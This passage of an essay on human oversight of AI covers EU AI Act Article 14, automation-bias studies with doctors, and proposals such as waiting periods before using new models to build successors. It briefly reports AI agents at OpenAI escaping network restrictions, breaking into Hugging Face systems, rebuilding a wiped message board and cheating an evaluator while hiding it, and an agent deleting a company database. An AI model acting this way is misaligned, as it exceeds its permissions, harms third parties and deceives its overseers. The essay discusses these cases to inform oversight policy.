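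A single time limit would not suit every system, because the same article covers both gas networks and hiring software, and a recruiter can usually take a day to reconsider a decision. But the law could require each provider to state how long intervention takes, how long the overseer has to intervene, and how it measured both, as nuclear plants do when they time manual actions.

The gas provider could then fix the problem by changing the machine. If the software could raise pressure at only a quarter of the original speed, the operator would have 160 seconds and a margin of 100 seconds. A mechanical valve that released excess pressure would protect homes even if the operator did nothing.

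Workload can create the same shortage of time in an office. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with experience in the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers wanted ideas for a better screen and did not measure how many errors people caught, but the time was clearly too short.

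### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would judge the gas system by whether it is under "meaningful human control" rather than by whether its operator can stop it in time. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the best-known theory of it, and argues that someone who merely pushes a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but does not have meaningful control.

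Their theory has two conditions. The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The second, *tracing*, is that people can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes to AI, quotes a later formulation that requires this person to have "a proper moral understanding" of the system.

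The conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their account, people control an action if it results from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to actions people carry out through machines.

A system can meet both conditions even if nobody could interrupt it in time. The fighter jets' automatic ground collision avoidance meets them when the pilot is unconscious, because it responds to what pilots want, which is to fly low without hitting the ground, and its engineers understand how it works. By contrast, the crews of the Patriot batteries in Iraq could veto a shot, but the software did not respond to the most important fact, that the aircraft was friendly.

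Other scholars think control over weapons requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Their position is strongest when designers have failed to anticipate something. In the Philadelphia test, for example, a person approving each submission could have stopped the false police tip, which the instructions did not rule out.

Meaningful human control is therefore a good aim for designers but hard to apply as a legal test. An inspector can time an operator's response, but has no comparable way to measure how well a system responds to human reasons. Liu and Xu also report that the term has no generally accepted definition, though one they cite requires that people be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system.

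### Ben Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. He found that they rarely cited evidence that human oversight works, and that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

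His second objection is that government officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected because they believe a human reviewer will catch its errors. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it was untrustworthy or violated basic rights.

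### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) supports Green's first objection. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

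The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the picture on the screen came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants gave the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time in that block. When the researchers asked about the study afterward, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen said they had noticed a change when asked directly whether the system had changed.

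Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This was meant to keep them thinking independently, but it did not help. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, so its advice was leading them to abandon correct answers.

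Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so lack of time does not explain the result. They failed to recognize that the AI had become unreliable, and a stop button would not have helped them recognize it.

The experiment differed from ordinary medicine in that participants had no patient to examine and the AI got worse much faster than most real systems would. Every participant also saw the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results. But the researchers point out that time pressure and competing tasks would probably make oversight harder in a clinic.

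Other studies have found automation bias among doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

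Training people about AI does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 physicians, those given flawed advice from a language model averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect, but it gives little reason to expect much from Article 14's awareness clause.

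Telling doctors to override the AI more often could also backfire. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often reject correct suggestions in favor of their first impressions. In Schlicker and colleagues' first block, oversight made the results worse, as the AI was right 90% of the time and the people overseeing it only 81%.

### The case for keeping the duty

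The evidence that individual reviewers are unreliable is strong, but Article 14 does not rely only on them. It also requires the provider to make oversight effective. If tests show that most users miss the same fault, the provider can't fairly blame a careless user. It would have to improve the display, warn users when the AI is uncertain or limit what the system can do.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, says a better design could include a screen that shows suggested interventions and lets the user start, end or undo one quickly. Most interventions would be temporary. For example, a driver could pause automatic parking while a group of children walked past, and the car would then finish parking by itself. A pause like this disrupts little, so a driver who is unsure has less reason to hesitate than with an emergency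 stop. Herrmann adds that if people have to intervene routinely, the organization should change or replace the AI.

The deployer's duty to monitor the system could also catch failures that individual doctors miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases. Suppose a hospital compares 100 of an AI system's results each week with confirmed diagnoses. If accuracy fell from 96% to 60%, weekly errors would rise from about 4 to about 40, which would be obvious within a week. A doctor who saw five of those patients would get about two wrong results and might never learn they were wrong.

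This is closer to the institutional oversight Green wants, though it starts after the hospital has adopted the system. It also cannot protect the first patients affected, so it suits gradual declines better than sudden, fatal failures.

A second defense of the duty is that it makes someone responsible. If a reviewer had 15 seconds per case, her employer would have to explain how that counted as support. Green's worry about blame would still be justified if courts looked only at who made the final decision. Incentives can also discourage people from using their authority. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that US doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who fears this may accept advice she believes is wrong, even if she has the legal right to reject it.

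### Standards and proposals for measuring oversight

Technical standards could supply the tests that Article 14 lacks. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that if providers follow the official standards, authorities will presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act (a "presumption of conformity"). A standard that required a timed test would therefore greatly influence providers, but one that required only a written procedure could protect a provider whose stop button is useless in practice.

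These standards are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the oversight articles. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its own *Human oversight guideline*.

Evidence of compliance can be very thin. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organizations often point to an organizational chart as evidence that they have assigned oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted forum Futurium, suggests a more demanding check, in which an organization should be able to show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and which version of the model produced the recommendation.

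Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define success: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Either test can be too easy by itself. If an AI is always wrong, an overseer can pass the first test by getting a single case right. A doctor with an excellent AI can pass the second by doing better than she would alone, even if she makes the AI's results worse. Regulators would learn more by applying both tests.

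To apply them, a hospital would need to know what its doctors would have decided without the AI's help. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* proposes recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, along with the time taken and the workload. The hospital could then count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

Such records provide little evidence about how operators handle rare emergencies. A gas operator might work for years without facing a dangerous fault, and her fast responses to harmless alarms would not show whether she could handle such a fault. To find out, the provider would have to time her response to an unexpected simulated fault. None of these proposals sets a minimum margin that a system would need to meet.

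## AI development: proposals to leave time for checking

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed one for AI development itself. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The proposal concerns a timescale of months, as does Wiener's story of the bottle factory whose owner learned too late to stop production. AI companies already use their models to write code and to make their chips run more efficiently. The better a model is at this work, the sooner the company can build the next one. But people still have to test each model, work out what the results mean and decide what to allow. If that takes longer than building the next model, the company will be using models that nobody has finished checking to build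 new ones.

Engineers can take weeks to understand what an AI system has done, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

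### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people took to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour time horizon may finish a task of that length much faster than a person would, but it fails about half of such tasks.

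A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) over *d* days. If the trend continued, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 39 hours after 60 days and 48 hours after 90. By the end of a three-month safety review, the newest models would be able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as at the start.

None of this directly measures loss of control. The time horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, not whether the model stays within its permissions or whether anyone would notice if it didn't. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds with one command. Checking time also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the horizon, since a person can sometimes verify in minutes a result that would have taken days to produce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a widening gap between capability and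 control does not alone prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

Models are also weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

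### How much AI speeds up AI research

The companies' own rate of progress is a better guide to the time available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

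If AI development doubles in speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months, and a three-month review takes up half of that time instead of a quarter.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

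A twofold speedup also does not prove that progress will become self-accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a better model does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces a better model. The extra work could come to add less to the total effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI labor can't fully replace. Davidson concludes that the speedup so far rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that bottlenecks could still appear later.

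### From the July letter to Amodei's proposal

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not demand an immediate slowdown. They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI backed the effort, saying that the world might need to pace AI in the future.

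In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on November 30 with an outline for US legislation. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

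The waiting period is Amodei's "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Companies have done this for years on a small scale. He wants to prevent the extreme version, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models.

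Anthropic will impose a 14-day wait on itself as an experiment and says the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days.

### What would happen during the wait

Amodei's outline also describes the checks. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The assessment would include whether the model behaves as intended, whether staff can monitor it and whether it is secure. Government agencies or licensed testers would run their own tests. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, with roughly an employee's access, and verify that its safety measures worked as described. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable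 risk.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed version. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, which would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow its early use for one purpose, such as countering a model already causing damage. The wait might need to grow because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many agents working together. If a test of a model's long-term behavior took a week, a 14-day wait would allow only two such tests in a row, with no time to study the second.

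The rule for what happens when a waiting period ends matters as much as the period's length. Suppose tests take 30 days, interpreting them takes 20 and the agency needs 25 to decide. That adds up to 75 days, so a 60-day wait is 15 days too short. If the restriction ends automatically after 60 days, the company can start using the model before the agency has decided. If the model stays restricted until the agency approves it, a late decision delays its use but doesn't reduce safety. Similarly, a car under UN Regulation 157 stops if its driver fails to respond. However, requiring approval could let a slow or overcautious agency block a safe model indefinitely. A fixed wait that the agency can extend, with published reasons, is a reasonable compromise if the agency has enough staff to notice a problem before the deadline.

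### How much time a wait would gain

The waiting period would delay the most capable AI by much less than it might seem. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for.

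| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. The two sets of results are not independent because they use the same model, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain.

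The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. At METR's rate of growth, a model 60 days behind the newest has about two thirds of its time horizon, so researchers lose only some of the AI's help. In August, the AI Futures Project discussed a proposal that would have let AI researchers use only models trained at least nine months earlier, whose time horizon would be less than a fifth of the newest model's.

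Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock object that his 60-day wait would gain only about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

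These criticisms show that a short wait is a poor way to postpone superintelligence. They are weaker against its other purpose, which is to give people time to check each model before it helps build another. If the checks take 50 days, a 60-day wait leaves enough time for them, even if it barely delays superintelligence. But a completed check may mean little if nobody yet knows how to tell whether a very capable model is safe. Lifland thinks the necessary research will take many years, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

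A fixed wait could also be unnecessary. It would hold back a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one, delaying medical and other benefits. If a shortage of computing power slowed progress anyway, people might have enough time without a required wait. The case for a wait is therefore strongest if it is treated as insurance and regulators can change its length as they learn how long the checks take and how many problems the checks find.

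### Who benefits and who could cheat

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would benefit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from it. Audits and resident evaluators would cost a small company a larger share of its budget. But the wait would affect the leading companies most if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does. Amodei also opposes two provisions that would help a large company: a federal law that broadly overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with him on both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

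A company that voluntarily waits to use its new models is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. If two companies had equally good models and only one waited 60 days to use each new one, the other could do its research with models whose time horizon was about 1.5 times as long. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on companies to coordinate, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

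A US law would solve this problem among American companies but not between countries. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can protect the lead with export controls. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. That effect would last only as long as Chinese companies relied on American work, so a wait of a few months is easier to defend than a slowdown of several years, which would probably require an agreement with China.

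Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. Enforcement is also difficult. A hash can prove that a company had a particular model on a particular date, but not that nobody used it. To check that, inspectors would also need records of what ran on the company's computers, or evaluators on site.

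A company might also avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of which counts as "significant". The version by annawang closes this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. Someone would still have to decide how much improvement is significant, and a company could understate what its new model can do.

### Using AI to speed up the checks

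If AI speeds up research, it could also speed up checking, so a short wait might be enough. Automated tools can already search more records than people could read, as in Anthropic's search for past incidents. Anthropic's 14-day rule bars a new model from research on improving capabilities, so the company could still use it for safety research during that time.

How much time this saves depends on which steps people still do. Suppose a review takes 60 days, with 40 for running tests and 20 for people to interpret the results and decide. If AI makes the tests ten times as fast, the review still takes 24 days, and even faster tests could not bring it below 20.

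AI may also be least helpful where reviewers most need it. The models that failed to design a useful test for METR were much better at tasks with answers a computer can check, but deciding what to test, or whether a strange result matters, takes judgment. A model that checks a similar model may miss the same problems. The model being checked may also try to deceive it, as the agents at OpenAI did when they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. AI can shorten the routine parts of a review, but a regulator should measure how much time this saves before shortening the wait.

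### Time to say no

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues treat time as one of the conditions of human control. They distinguish *technical control*, whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from *institutional control*, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A safety director who can halt a model's use has little control if she receives the test results after the model has helped build the next one.

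Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every 45 days and has one team that needs 60 days to check each one. In a year it would build eight models and finish checking six. A second team could clear the backlog, but each check would still take 60 days, so the next model would be ready before the check ended.

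Publishing the clocks would not force anyone to slow down. The paper presents this as an advantage, because one company could publish its clocks immediately without waiting for its rivals. Contracts and laws that give outsiders the power to stop a model would come later. The paper also proposes that companies show they have used or tested their power to stop, or admit that they haven't.

With the clocks alone, a company can make its checking time look better by checking less, so it would also need to publish what it checked and how often a check changed a decision. An outside body would have to confirm the figures.
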